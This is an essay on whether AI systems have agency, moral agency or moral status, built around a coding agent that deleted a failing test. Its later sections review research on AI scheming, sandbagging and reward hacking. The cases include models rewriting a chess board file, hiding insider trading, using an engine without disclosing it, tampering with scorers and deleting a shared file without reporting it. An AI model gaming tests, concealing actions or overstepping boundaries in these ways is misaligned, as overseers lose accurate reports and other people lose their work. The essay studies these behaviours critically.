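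Dung objects that Butlin's conditions for acting for reasons are too weak. Forward search amounts to goal-directed control, which Dung already counts under his dimension of goal-directedness. The brain also runs calculations about outcomes, such as those that steer an arm towards a cup, that the person can neither reflect on nor consciously experience. These calculations are not the person's reasons. To treat reasons as the system's own, Dung looks for beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons and to endorse or revise them.

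His test for beliefs comes from the philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. To count as beliefs, a system's informational states must be separate enough from its motivational states to combine with each other and with different goals. They must also have some inner structure, such as parts that stand for objects and properties, and must change in response to new evidence. Evidence that a system meets these conditions could come from its behaviour, its algorithms, tests of whether it can monitor its own thinking, and methods that track its internal representations.

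AlphaGo more clearly meets one of these criteria, and the coding agent the other. AlphaGo searches ahead explicitly, but it has mostly learned which moves look strong and how likely a position is to lead to victory, and this knowledge is already tied to winning. It cannot use that knowledge to teach a beginner or to lose narrowly to a child. The coding agent can use what it knows about a file to repair it, sabotage it or explain it, depending on the request, so it is much better at combining information with different goals. It is less clear whether the agent looks ahead in Butlin's sense. It can write out the likely results of several commands before choosing one, but the written comparison may not produce the choice.

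Dung leaves open whether the two conditions are necessary. This is wise, because an infant reaching for a toy does not review its reasons. He also assumes that intentional agency does not require consciousness, which he calls controversial. If it does require consciousness, no amount of forward search or written reflection would be enough.

### What a language model wants

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). According to interpretationism, a system has the desires that are part of the best overall explanation of its behaviour, so the evidence comes from comparing explanations. Dung suggests that we can best predict what a sufficiently complex foundation model will do by treating accurate text prediction as its goal. A foundation model is one that developers have trained on text but not yet turned into an assistant. The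 same assumption would predict ChatGPT's behaviour poorly, because the most likely continuation of an angry email exchange is another angry email, but a chatbot will often offer a calmer draft.

"It wants to help" and "it wants to please the user" both fit that example. To separate them, an evaluator has to find cases where the two explanations make different predictions, such as a proud user with a faulty proof. If the model points out the error only when the user seems able to bear it, that supports the second explanation. The result also has to hold across different kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman's utility functions predicted models' stated choices very well but not how hard the models worked for the outcomes they chose. Even by interpretationist standards, a desire that shows up only in answers to questions about desires is a weak case of desire.

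Lederman and Mahowald offer a different kind of evidence. Most of what a model writes could get its meaning from the human texts it learned from, as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. This explanation fails when a model makes up a name for something new, such as a bug nobody has described, and keeps using it. The name has no earlier human use to inherit its meaning from, but an intention to refer to the bug would easily explain that meaning. They stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have such attitudes and makes no claim about consciousness. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in the opposite direction in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They claim that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that language models cannot plausibly have them, and conclude that the models' outputs mean nothing. Anyone who finds it obvious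 that the new name refers to the bug has a reason to doubt one of their premises.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, require both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. This standard would rule out Block's table and comes closer to Dretske's. Their verdict is tentative, mainly because the evidence for stable dispositions is inconclusive.

The scaffold makes it easier to find something that works like a desire. *AI Wellbeing* discusses simulated characters that run on a language model. One character's initial description included planning a Valentine's Day party. The software uses a character's goals to decide what to attend to. The request given to the coding agent plays a similar part, and the model receives it again at every step. The request can play this part even though it came from the programmer, since employees who carry out a manager's wishes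 also act for reasons.

This raises the question of what has the desire. One model may serve thousands of users at once, and only one of those conversations contains the failing test. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we are talking to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of a particular conversation. He credits them with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", meaning that their behaviour can be interpreted as if they had beliefs and desires, and leaves aside whether these states are genuine. An evaluator who uses these terms can report everything an interpretationist would measure without accepting that a system has a goal whenever attributing one predicts its behaviour well.

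Dung and Thormann (2026) likewise leave open whether mental states would belong to a model, an instance or a conversation. They also show that researchers use "role play" for several potentially contradictory explanations of why models deceive. If the coding agent was only playing a harried engineer, the wish to get the tests to pass might belong to the character. But the agent still deleted the file, so a role-play explanation must include how a character's wish could cause the agent to run a command.

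### Building intention into the measure

Wilson and colleagues want measures of agency to include intention and rationality. Drawing on Davidson, they require that an action be based on the system's beliefs and desires, that it follow rationally from them, and that an observer be able to explain it by tracing it back to them. They argue that autonomy and goal-directedness leave out too much of what people recognise as agency in humans.

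An observer can inspect all of this in the simulated maze, where the model specifies belief and desire more exactly than most versions of the standard theory do. The agent's belief is a probability for each place the cheese might be, which it updates on evidence. Its desire is a second set of probabilities, over what it might observe, with a high probability for cheese and a low one for shocks. The agent chooses the action that best reduces both its uncertainty and the gap between what it expects and what it prefers. Before the agent visits the cue, an observer can see that it gives each arm a probability of one half and prefers cheese, and can work out why it visits the cue.

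The criteria are less useful for comparing systems. An agent of this design cannot fail the rationality test, because Wilson and colleagues attribute any strange behaviour to its beliefs, preferences or assumptions, never its way of deciding. Explainability is also a doubtful requirement, because Davidson required that beliefs and desires cause the action, not that anyone be able to trace them. If tracing were necessary, the coding agent could become an intentional agent just because somebody published a better method for reading its activations.

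Potential empowerment, the number they calculate, does not measure intention either, because it ignores what the agent prefers. They note that actual empowerment would give their cheese-loving agent a score of zero at every stage. Their case for a richer definition is stronger than their metric. An evaluator who agrees with them would do better to report the evidence about beliefs and preferences separately.

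### Verdicts on the four examples

Few of these authors discuss all four test systems, so most entries below apply their criteria to cases they did not consider. They also set different standards, since Frankfurt gives criteria for being a person, while Barandiaran and colleagues give criteria for the simplest kind of agency.

| Account and what it requires | Thermostat | Factory robot | AlphaGo | Coding agent |
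|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: a belief and a desire cause the action in the right way | Very doubtful | Very doubtful | Open | Open |
| Frankfurt: caring which of one's desires wins | No | No | No | Open |
| Barandiaran and colleagues: own boundary, activity and norms | No | No | No | No |
| Dennett: beliefs and goals predict it well | Limiting case | Limiting case | Yes | Yes, but which goals is open |
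| Dretske: learned states do their work because of what they represent | No | No if programmed by hand, open if trained | Yes, on Butlin's reading | Yes, on Butlin's reading |
| Butlin: forward search with a model of the environment | No | Only if it plans its movements this way | Yes | Open |
| Dung: beliefs, and reflection on one's reasons | Conditions not met | Conditions not met | No reflection | Open |
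| Wilson and colleagues: rational action traceable to beliefs and desires | No | Only if built with explicit beliefs and preferences | Partly, as its networks are hard to trace | Open |

Dung does not say that the conditions in his row are necessary, so a case that does not meet them is, strictly speaking, also open.

Experiments could fill in some of the open entries. For example, researchers could check whether the coding agent compares the results of deleting a test and editing the code before it picks one, and whether changing that comparison changes its choice. The open entries in Davidson's row are harder to fill. Even with a complete account of how AlphaGo evaluates a position, researchers would have to decide how simple a state can be and still count as a belief, and Davidson's causal theory of action gives no criterion for that.

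## Moral agency and moral status

Even if researchers established that the coding agent deleted the test file for a reason of its own, the engineer who wrote that it "cheated" could still be wrong. A two-year-old who hides a broken cup also acts for a reason, but people don't blame the child as they would an adult, because blame is appropriate only for moral agents. Definitions of moral agency emphasise responsibility and, according to Brey (2014), the ability to reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong. Experiments can provide evidence about a system's capacity to reason about right and wrong, but whether people should hold it responsible is partly a moral question.

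### Control, understanding and moral reasons

Philosophers usually set three conditions for moral responsibility: control over the action, an understanding of what one is doing, and the ability to respond to moral reasons. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects a mislabelled drug does not know what is in the syringe. Both have an excuse for that one action but remain moral agents. A two-year-old cannot yet respond to moral reasons, so is not a moral agent.

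John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an influential account of control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They require the process that leads to an action, which they call its mechanism, to respond to reasons. *Receptivity* is the ability to recognise reasons, in a pattern that an observer could understand and that includes some moral reasons. *Reactivity* is the ability to act on them, and the requirement for it is weaker. It is enough that the same process would lead the agent to act differently in at least one situation where there was good reason to. A stricter requirement would excuse everyone who knows better but usually gives in to temptation. The mechanism must also be the agent's own, which involves seeing oneself as a fair target of praise and blame.

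A programmer could test part of this on the coding agent. Suppose the failing test is the only check that stops the payment software from charging customers twice. The programmer reruns the task many times, each time including one of three notes about the test: a double charge would affect ten customers, it would affect ten thousand, or the company no longer uses the feature. If the agent keeps the test for ten customers but deletes it for ten thousand, its responses follow no understandable pattern. If it keeps the test in both cases and deletes it only when the feature is unused, it behaves as a receptive and reactive agent would. The experiment would not show that the agent sees itself as a fair target of blame, and philosophers dispute whether such a pattern shows any grasp of the reasons.

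### Why high scores imply neither agency nor patienthood

A moral patient need not meet any of these conditions. A newborn cannot plan and depends on others for everything, so it would score near the bottom of any scale of autonomy or causal reach. Its interests still count, and most people think a dog's do too. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, holds that every moral agent is also a moral patient, but allows that some moral patients may not be moral agents.

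High scores on these measures do not make a system a moral agent or a moral patient. The thermostat runs for years without supervision and gets the maximum score for goal-directedness per decision, but nobody owes it anything or could sensibly blame it when a room is cold. AlphaGo is a harder case because, as Behdadi and Munthe (2020) point out in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, it seems able to meet a standard of practical rationality within Go. But its only input is the position on the board. If winning a game would cause someone's death, AlphaGo could not receive that information, and so could not respond to it, however well it played.

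Some of the confusion comes from the word "autonomy". Véliz reviews eight meanings that the philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguished. The one closest to the engineers' meaning is getting by without other people's help, which is also true of a tornado. Véliz finds only two of the eight relevant to moral agency: governing oneself by values that one can reflect on and endorse, and responding to reasons. Scales of machine autonomy measure neither. A bank clerk who only follows a manager's step-by-step instructions would be at level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale, but would still be to blame for knowingly helping the manager steal. A coding agent at level 5 needs no user involvement, but it may take its goal from a line in a settings file without ever evaluating that goal.

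Goal-directedness is not good evidence of moral agency either. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced systems would develop "drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. Véliz accepts that goal-driven behaviour can reveal how dangerous a system is. It would be evidence of moral agency only if the system could also evaluate whether its goal was worth pursuing and change course if it was not.

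### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that something can be a moral agent without mental states, free will or responsibility. On their view, agency depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer chooses to record. At a suitable level, an agent responds to its environment (interactivity), can change its state without an outside stimulus (autonomy), and can change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability). It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

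"On the Morality of Artificial Agents" uses MENACE, a machine for playing noughts and crosses, to show that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which it is observed. Donald Michie built MENACE from about 300 matchboxes, each standing for a position and containing coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads drawn in that game, and after a draw or a win, adds more of the same colours, so MENACE gradually stops losing. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees the machine change how it plays, so at that level it is adaptive and counts as an agent. Someone who can also see inside the boxes finds one fixed rule for drawing and replacing beads, so at that level it is neither adaptive nor an agent. Similarly, a user may find that a coding agent learns from one session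 to the next, while an engineer who reads its memory files sees a model with fixed weights responding to a longer input.

In their main argument, Floridi and Sanders imagine a recording of two hospital carers, one human and one artificial. Both respond to patients, make their own decisions and revise their procedures with experience. One kills a patient and the other cures one. Floridi and Sanders argue that a viewer who cannot tell which carer is human has to count both as moral agents.

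To the objection that the recording leaves out the carers' intentions, Floridi and Sanders reply that intentions matter for whether an agent is *responsible*, meaning it deserves praise or blame, but not for whether it is *accountable*, meaning it is the source of the good or evil. For example, a rescue dog saves lives even though it is only playing a game, and Oedipus killed his father without knowing who he was. People can also correct a source of harm without blaming it, and Floridi and Sanders suggest modifying, disconnecting or deleting a harmful program.

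Véliz objects that nobody can identify something as a moral agent without also treating it as a fair target of praise and blame. Having a moral impact is not enough to make something a moral agent, since hurricanes have a moral impact too. Floridi and Sanders could answer that a hurricane doesn't adapt. But they also compare re-engineering a program to raising the banks of a river, which people do without calling the river a moral agent.

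Their account of moral goodness has the same weakness. They call an agent good if it stays within a threshold people have agreed on, such as the share of messages an email filter may misfile. With a tolerance of 1%, a filter that misfiles 9 messages in 1,000 would be morally good, and one that misfiles 11 would be evil. It would be just as accurate to call the first filter "within specification" and the second "defective".

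Much of this dispute is about how to define "moral agent". Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to blame software, so under the usual definition, which includes responsibility, they would also have to deny that the coding agent is a moral agent.

### Whether a moral agent must be able to feel

Véliz asks readers to imagine *moral zombies*, creatures that behave exactly as human moral agents do but feel nothing. They give to charity and betray their friends, without compassion or guilt. Véliz argues that they could not be moral agents:

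1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Acting for a moral reason requires understanding why it matters and caring about it.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can understand what it means to hurt or help someone, or value anything.
4. Algorithms feel nothing, so they are not moral agents.

For example, a robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping. The shopper's aching arms would give a person a reason to help, but Véliz says the robot has only an instruction, because it does not know what aching arms feel like. Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame.

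The third premise is the most doubtful. Véliz does not require experience of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But some moral reasons have little to do with pain. If the coding agent has promised the programmer that it will leave the tests alone, it has a reason not to delete them, and a being without feelings might understand that a promise rules out certain actions. Véliz could reply that nothing would matter to such a being, so the promise would be only a weighted item on a list. This reply depends on David Hume's view that belief alone cannot move anyone to act morally. Readers who share that view should find the argument strong, but followers of Kant, who think that reason alone can motivate, have much less cause to accept it.

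Véliz also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. This fits the theory, but the people studied all feel something, so the correlation cannot show that a being without feelings is unable to care.

Véliz's supporting claim that software can be programmed but not persuaded with good reasons was fair for most software in 2021, but it is now outdated. Coding agents often change course when given an argument in plain English, as GPT-5 mini did in Saebo and colleagues' experiments. This doesn't refute Véliz, because words might steer a system that does not grasp them as reasons, but critics can no longer cite unresponsiveness to argument as evidence against moral agency.

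Behdadi and Munthe respond to the fourth premise by pointing out that people cannot observe one another's feelings directly either. We infer them from behaviour, so a machine that showed all the same signs would have a claim to the same treatment. Véliz answers that algorithms resemble us only in some tasks, and that feeling may require a body with a racing heart and sweating skin. Another reason for caution is that language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing about guilt and regret, so we would expect them to apologise fluently whether or not they felt anything.

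### Practical questions instead

Behdadi and Munthe propose asking how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding one another responsible, instead of asking whether machines are moral agents. They reviewed the debate and found that the two main camps often mean different things by "moral agent", and that both have to rely on the same observable signs in practice. Settling the theoretical dispute might therefore change very little.

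Much useful work does not require a theory of moral agency. Cheong and colleagues reviewed 33 philosophy papers on AI agents and recommended that software teams decide which choices an agent must refer to a person, keep the agent's changes small enough to review, back up written instructions with checks, watch for changes to tests, and record who approved what. An alert for changes to tests would have revealed the deleted file immediately, whatever kind of agent deleted it.

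Véliz finds the approach unsatisfying because the practical questions lead back to the theoretical one. If AI systems are moral agents, we should presumably hold them to account; otherwise, someone else has to answer for what they do. This objection seems right about blame, since a team needs some view of what makes anyone deserve blame before it can decide whether an agent does. It doesn't need a theory of moral agency to decide who reviews the agent's code.

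Behdadi and Munthe acknowledge a related difficulty, which they call the *demarcation problem*. A criterion for moral agency that excludes every machine may also exclude some people who should count as moral agents, and loosening it to include them may let in machines. For example, a rule that moral agents must be able to state and defend their principles would exclude some adults with intellectual disabilities who keep promises and apologise when they break them, but a language model could easily satisfy it.

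The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from the need for caution. Behdadi and Munthe would rather treat some non-agents as moral agents than exclude a real one. Véliz worries that blaming software lets the people who built it escape responsibility. Véliz's worry seems more serious for now, because blaming a tool may leave victims with nobody accountable to them, while a moral agent that people wrongly excuse loses some respect. If the question were whose suffering counts, caution would favour inclusion.

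### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes no person deserves blame for what a machine does, so if the coding agent cannot deserve blame, perhaps no one does. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that does not. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. In each case, the responsible party had control over what went wrong.

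Machines that learn while in use do not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns by trial and error to adapt to a building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. A system that learns this way has to make some mistakes, and its manufacturer could not have predicted this one. Since responsibility requires control, Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed. The argument also applies to the coding agent, even though its weights do not change while it works, because nobody specified the deletion or could have predicted it exactly.

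The argument requires too much foresight. The manufacturer could not know that the lift would strand this executive on this day, but did know that it would sometimes strand someone. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it is no guarantee against errors. Yet people are often responsible for risks that they know only statistically. A drunk driver who hits someone is responsible even without having known whom he would hit. A programmer who lets an agent delete files without backups can be at fault without foreseeing which file it will delete.

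In one of Matthias's own examples, developers can be asked to defend a choice they made. Their system for diagnosing lung cancer raises more false alarms because they wanted it to miss as few cancers as possible. Matthias thinks they chose correctly, and he may well be right. But because they chose this trade-off, a false alarm is a foreseeable result of their decision, and they can explain it to the patient.

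A real gap in responsibility remains where everyone took reasonable care, though this is not unique to learning machines. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. Learning systems may make blameless accidents much more common, which is a good reason to decide in advance who will pay for them.

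Blame is only one kind of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* entry distinguishes finding out who was at fault from determining what someone ought to do in future. Even if nobody was at fault for the deleted test, the team still has to restore it and reconsider the agent's permissions. Some philosophers suggest that a person could agree in advance to answer for a system. Behdadi and Munthe object that such an agreement couldn't remove the blame from a machine that was a moral agent and deserved it. This objection doesn't apply if the machine deserves no blame.

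### Whether "agency" hides the people involved

Some critics think talk of AI agency makes such gaps look larger than they are. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2017) argue that the people who design a machine control its behaviour. They warn of *sociotechnical blindness*, the belief that AI systems came to be as they are without human intervention. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, for example, it would be misleading to say "the software cheated", because people programmed the cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them.

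Chan and colleagues share this concern but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if we think AI systems cannot have agency, we will not recognise when we are giving up our own agency to them. Investigators of Volkswagen could look for the code that detected a test. Someone investigating the deleted file would find no such code, only the rewards that shaped the model, the permissions in the scaffold and a request to fix a bug. Johnson and Verdicchio's claim about control is therefore too strong for trained systems, but their warning still applies because people chose the rewards and permissions and made the request.

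Whether the word "agency" shifts blame is an empirical question. Chan and colleagues cite a survey about fictional AI robots in which respondents mostly held developers responsible and did not typically see the robots as moral agents. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not show how the word itself affects blame. A better test would be to describe the same accident to two groups, calling the system an "agent" for one and a "program" for the other, and compare whom they blame.

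Chan and colleagues argue that responsibility can stay with people, pointing out that employers can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. An employer does not specify an employee's every move but still answers for choosing an unsuitable person. Similarly, a company that deploys an unreliable coding agent cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody told the agent to delete anything.

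The comparison between the coding agent and an employee fails in other respects. An employee is a moral agent and usually shares the blame. Because the coding agent cannot share it, the employee's portion falls on other people or on nobody. A developer also bears more responsibility than an employer, because it trains the model and can retrain it, whereas employers hire people already shaped by parents, schools and earlier jobs. It is also unclear who the employer is when a programmer sets the task, one company grants the permissions, a second writes the scaffold and a third trains the model.

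Negligent hiring also requires that the employer should have noticed a risk. If an AI agent does something nobody had reason to expect, the comparison leaves the same responsibility gap Matthias described. Employers often have to pay for an employee's wrongdoing even when they did nothing wrong, but that rule doesn't determine who deserves the blame.

A working dog may be a better model. Behdadi and Munthe mention John Sullins's proposal to view machines as dogs that people breed and train for particular tasks. If a dog bites someone, its trainer and owner can both be at fault, but the dog is not to blame. The comparison is imperfect because a dog is a moral patient, and nobody has shown that the coding agent is one.

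### The robust agency argument

Most descriptive measures have no bearing on whether an AI system is a moral patient. The exception is an argument by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). They describe two routes by which AI systems might soon come to matter morally, one through consciousness and one through *robust agency*. The agency route does not assume that the system is conscious:

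1. Robust agency is enough to make something a moral patient.
2. Certain computational features, such as some forms of planning, reasoning and choosing actions, are enough for robust agency.
3. Some AI systems will have these features in the near future.

If all three premises are true, some AI systems will soon be moral patients. Long, Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic chance the premises are true, and that this is enough reason for AI companies to start assessing their systems and preparing policies.

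They distinguish three levels of agency that might count as robust. The last column of the table below adds the kind of behavioural evidence that could bear on each.

| Level | What it requires | Relevant behavioural evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Beliefs, desires and intentions that work together to produce actions | The system changes its actions when they stop serving its apparent goal |
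| Reflective | Also the ability to endorse or reject one's own beliefs, desires and intentions | When the system criticises one of its goals, it then pursues that goal less |
| Rational | Also the ability to judge whether they are justified, and to revise them on principle | The system applies the same principle to its own goals in unfamiliar cases |

The first premise is a moral claim, and it has some support. On one theory of welfare, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied, whatever the person feels. An AI system with real desires could then be better or worse off. Chalmers also imagines a *Vulcan*, a conscious being that never feels pleasure or pain. Killing one for convenience seems plainly wrong, which suggests that pleasure and pain are not all that matters. But the Vulcan is conscious, so someone who thinks that nothing can matter to a being without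 experience can agree that killing a Vulcan is wrong and still reject the premise.

A behavioural score can provide evidence about the third premise. A high score for goal-directedness is weak evidence, because the thermostat also gets one. Better evidence of desires would be a system that stopped performing an action once the result had lost its value, as a rat stops pressing a lever for food that made it ill. Autonomy and causal reach are mostly irrelevant. If the programmer withdraws the coding agent's permission to delete files, the agent's causal reach falls, but it would be strange if any interests it had now counted for less.

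Evidence that an AI system has robust agency cannot by itself settle whether the system is a moral patient. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that robust agency is enough for moral patienthood, and a separate 10% chance that a particular coding agent has it. The chance that the agent is a moral patient by this route is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. Strong test results might raise the 10% to 50%, and the total to 10%. Even proof that the agent had robust agency would raise the total only to 20%, because no experiment on the agent can show whether robust agency is enough. Whether a 2% chance already calls for precautions depends on how burdensome they would be and how badly people might treat the system without them.

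## Misreadings in AI evaluation

Evaluators sometimes claim slightly more than their results show, for example by going from "the agent deleted a failing test in 3 of 20 runs" to "the agent deceives its users". This is a problem of *construct validity*, which is how well a test measures the property people say it measures. Few evaluators would go as far as calling an agent a moral patient because of a test score.

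The ambiguity of the word "agent" makes evaluations easy to misread. Lassiter and Bent point out that a system may be called an agent because it calls tools, pursues an objective over many steps or adapts over time, although each of these needs a different evaluation. Even a good test of tool calls can therefore fail to measure agency well.

### Lessons from the ape-language studies

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on AI *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, and compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

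The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers, who were raising her like a child, were delighted, but nobody had worked out how often an ape that signs a lot would produce an apt pair by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who at first shared the excitement, then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. In one "sentence" of 16 signs, Nim asked repeatedly for an orange. He may simply have learned that frantic signing brings treats.

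Summerfield and colleagues find four similar faults in scheming research. It relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and uses mentalistic language that the results don't support. They add that some papers avoid these faults, and they do not rule out scheming.

A good example of anecdotal evidence comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The model supposedly tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. The prompts are not public, so readers cannot check whether they also included a hint to lie.

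### From capability to propensity

One of the studies that Summerfield and colleagues criticise concerns *sandbagging*, deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. The experimenters instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it did. They concluded that governments and developers must recognise the problem. Summerfield and colleagues object that the model may only have been following instructions, which would worry governments much less.

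The result shows that the model can hide what it knows when told to, which matters to a regulator who suspects that a developer might give that instruction. It is not evidence that a model would do so without being told. A more accurate report would say, "The model underperformed on dangerous questions when told to."

Another experiment comes closer to measuring a propensity. The experimenters gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and warned it that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. It scored lower than it did without this warning, although nobody had told it to fail. But the experimenters had supplied both the goal and the reason for failing. To estimate how often the model would sandbag in ordinary use, they would have to remove these one at a time and measure how much of the effect remained.

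### From a fitting goal to an intention

The research group Palisade told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 often rewrote the file that stored the board. Summerfield and colleagues cite a rate of 74% of games, and *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) cites 88% from a later version of the study.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 did this. They object that the study's definition of a "hack" also included unexpected moves, on the theory that they might be meant to confuse the engine. Such moves fit that goal, but we would also expect them from a weak player. Palisade could have compared how often the model made them in these games and in games it had a fair chance of winning.

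Rewriting the board is harder to explain as a blunder, but a model might still have thought it was allowed. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, examined a similar ambiguity with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The instructions said that the test would measure the model's ability to play chess. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then defined "your own ability" in the instructions as what the model could work out by its own reasoning. In five new runs, Astra never used the engine, and it lost every game.

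Five runs cannot rule out a rate as high as 45%, but a drop from 20 out of 20 is much too large to be chance. Whether Astra used the engine therefore depended heavily on an ambiguous phrase. The ambiguity doesn't explain why Astra failed to mention the engine, even though anyone reading the results would want to know about it. The evidence supports saying that Astra used an engine when the rules left this open, did not report it, and stopped when the rules excluded it. It does not show that Astra meant to deceive anyone.

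Journalists sometimes add an intention that the evaluators left out. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests of models on cybersecurity tasks. It defines cheating as an action outside a task's scope or against its rules, taken "in order to" reach a goal by a shortcut. As with the deleted test file, "in order to" can describe a pattern or a purpose, but AISI adds that the label does not necessarily imply deceptive intent. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that most "would not admit" having done anything wrong, which suggests that they knew they had, although AISI had mentioned genuine misunderstanding as a possible reason.

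A paper's title can also overstate its findings. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* reports that models judged, with better-than-chance accuracy, whether transcripts came from evaluations. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a program that can tell indoor from outdoor photographs does not know whether its own computer is indoors. The ability to classify transcripts may well help a model recognise its own situation, but the experimenters would have to test that separately.

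### Replies to the criticism

Summerfield and colleagues also answer objections they expect from other researchers, including that a single example is enough when the question is whether something can happen at all. They reply that when a tennis player wrongly calls a serve out, only a repeated pattern of such calls would show whether the player is cheating or made a mistake.

A single example can show that a behaviour is possible without showing how common it is. In one study, a model hid insider trading from its simulated manager. The researchers called this an "existence proof" and explicitly drew no conclusion about how likely such behaviour was in practice. This is a reasonable use of an anecdote, but it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence of a general tendency.

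Researchers can also reply that models change every few months, so a study with every possible control might come out too late to be useful. Summerfield and colleagues largely concede this, though they think the field favours speed too much. They are less sympathetic to the argument that catastrophic stakes justify accepting weaker evidence of scheming. They are right that high stakes don't make evidence stronger, but high stakes can make it sensible to act on weak evidence. For example, a company can restrict an agent's permissions after one alarming transcript without claiming to have more evidence than that.

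The hardest objection to dismiss is that models sometimes write out a deceptive plan before carrying it out. Summerfield and colleagues call this suggestive, but note that the written reasoning may only partly reflect how the model reaches an answer. For example, models often change an answer because of a hint without mentioning the hint. In AISI's tests, models often cheated without writing anything about it, which supports this caution. In other cases, they wrote that an action might be cheating and did it anyway.

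### From one setup to a trait of the model

Even a well-measured propensity may hold only for the model in a particular scaffold with particular instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The rate of cheating was 33.0% under the ordinary instructions and 8.5% under the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

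Neither number is a definitive cheating rate for these models. The study is good evidence that instructions matter but are not enough, since eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest version. It is weaker evidence about individual models. The 1,518 recorded runs work out to one attempt per model, task and set of instructions, so each model's rate under a given set of instructions comes from only 23 runs. Cheating rose under stricter instructions for four models, but with so few runs, a small rise could easily be chance.

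The other agents in a system can matter even more. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record had any entries. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Many agents rarely cheated alone, so testing only single agents would have badly underestimated how often the same models cheat in a team.

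Comparisons between models are still meaningful. If two models face the same tasks in the same scaffold and one cheats far more often, the difference must come from the models or from how well each suits that scaffold. AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and thinks that training methods strongly affect the rate. A statement such as "this model cheated in 12% of runs with these tools and instructions" is sounder than "this model is a cheat".

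### What Gray Swan counts as cheating

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents "cheat to complete ordinary tasks". The tracker covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

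Cheating, as defined in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams reuse. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

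Cheating ordinarily means knowingly breaking a rule, usually for some advantage. Tampering with a scorer often appears to fit that definition. But the agent that deleted the shared file may have known that the other team needed it, failed to check, or checked and misunderstood what it found. The other team loses its file in all three cases, so a safety test can reasonably count them all. The word "cheat" therefore implies an intent that the score does not establish. "Broke a rule or boundary" would describe the deletion more accurately.

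The average also doesn't show how the behaviour is distributed. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could mean that it cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 and never in the others. A company could avoid two known situations fairly easily, but would need general monitoring for a risk present in every scenario. It would need the results for each scenario to tell which case it faces.

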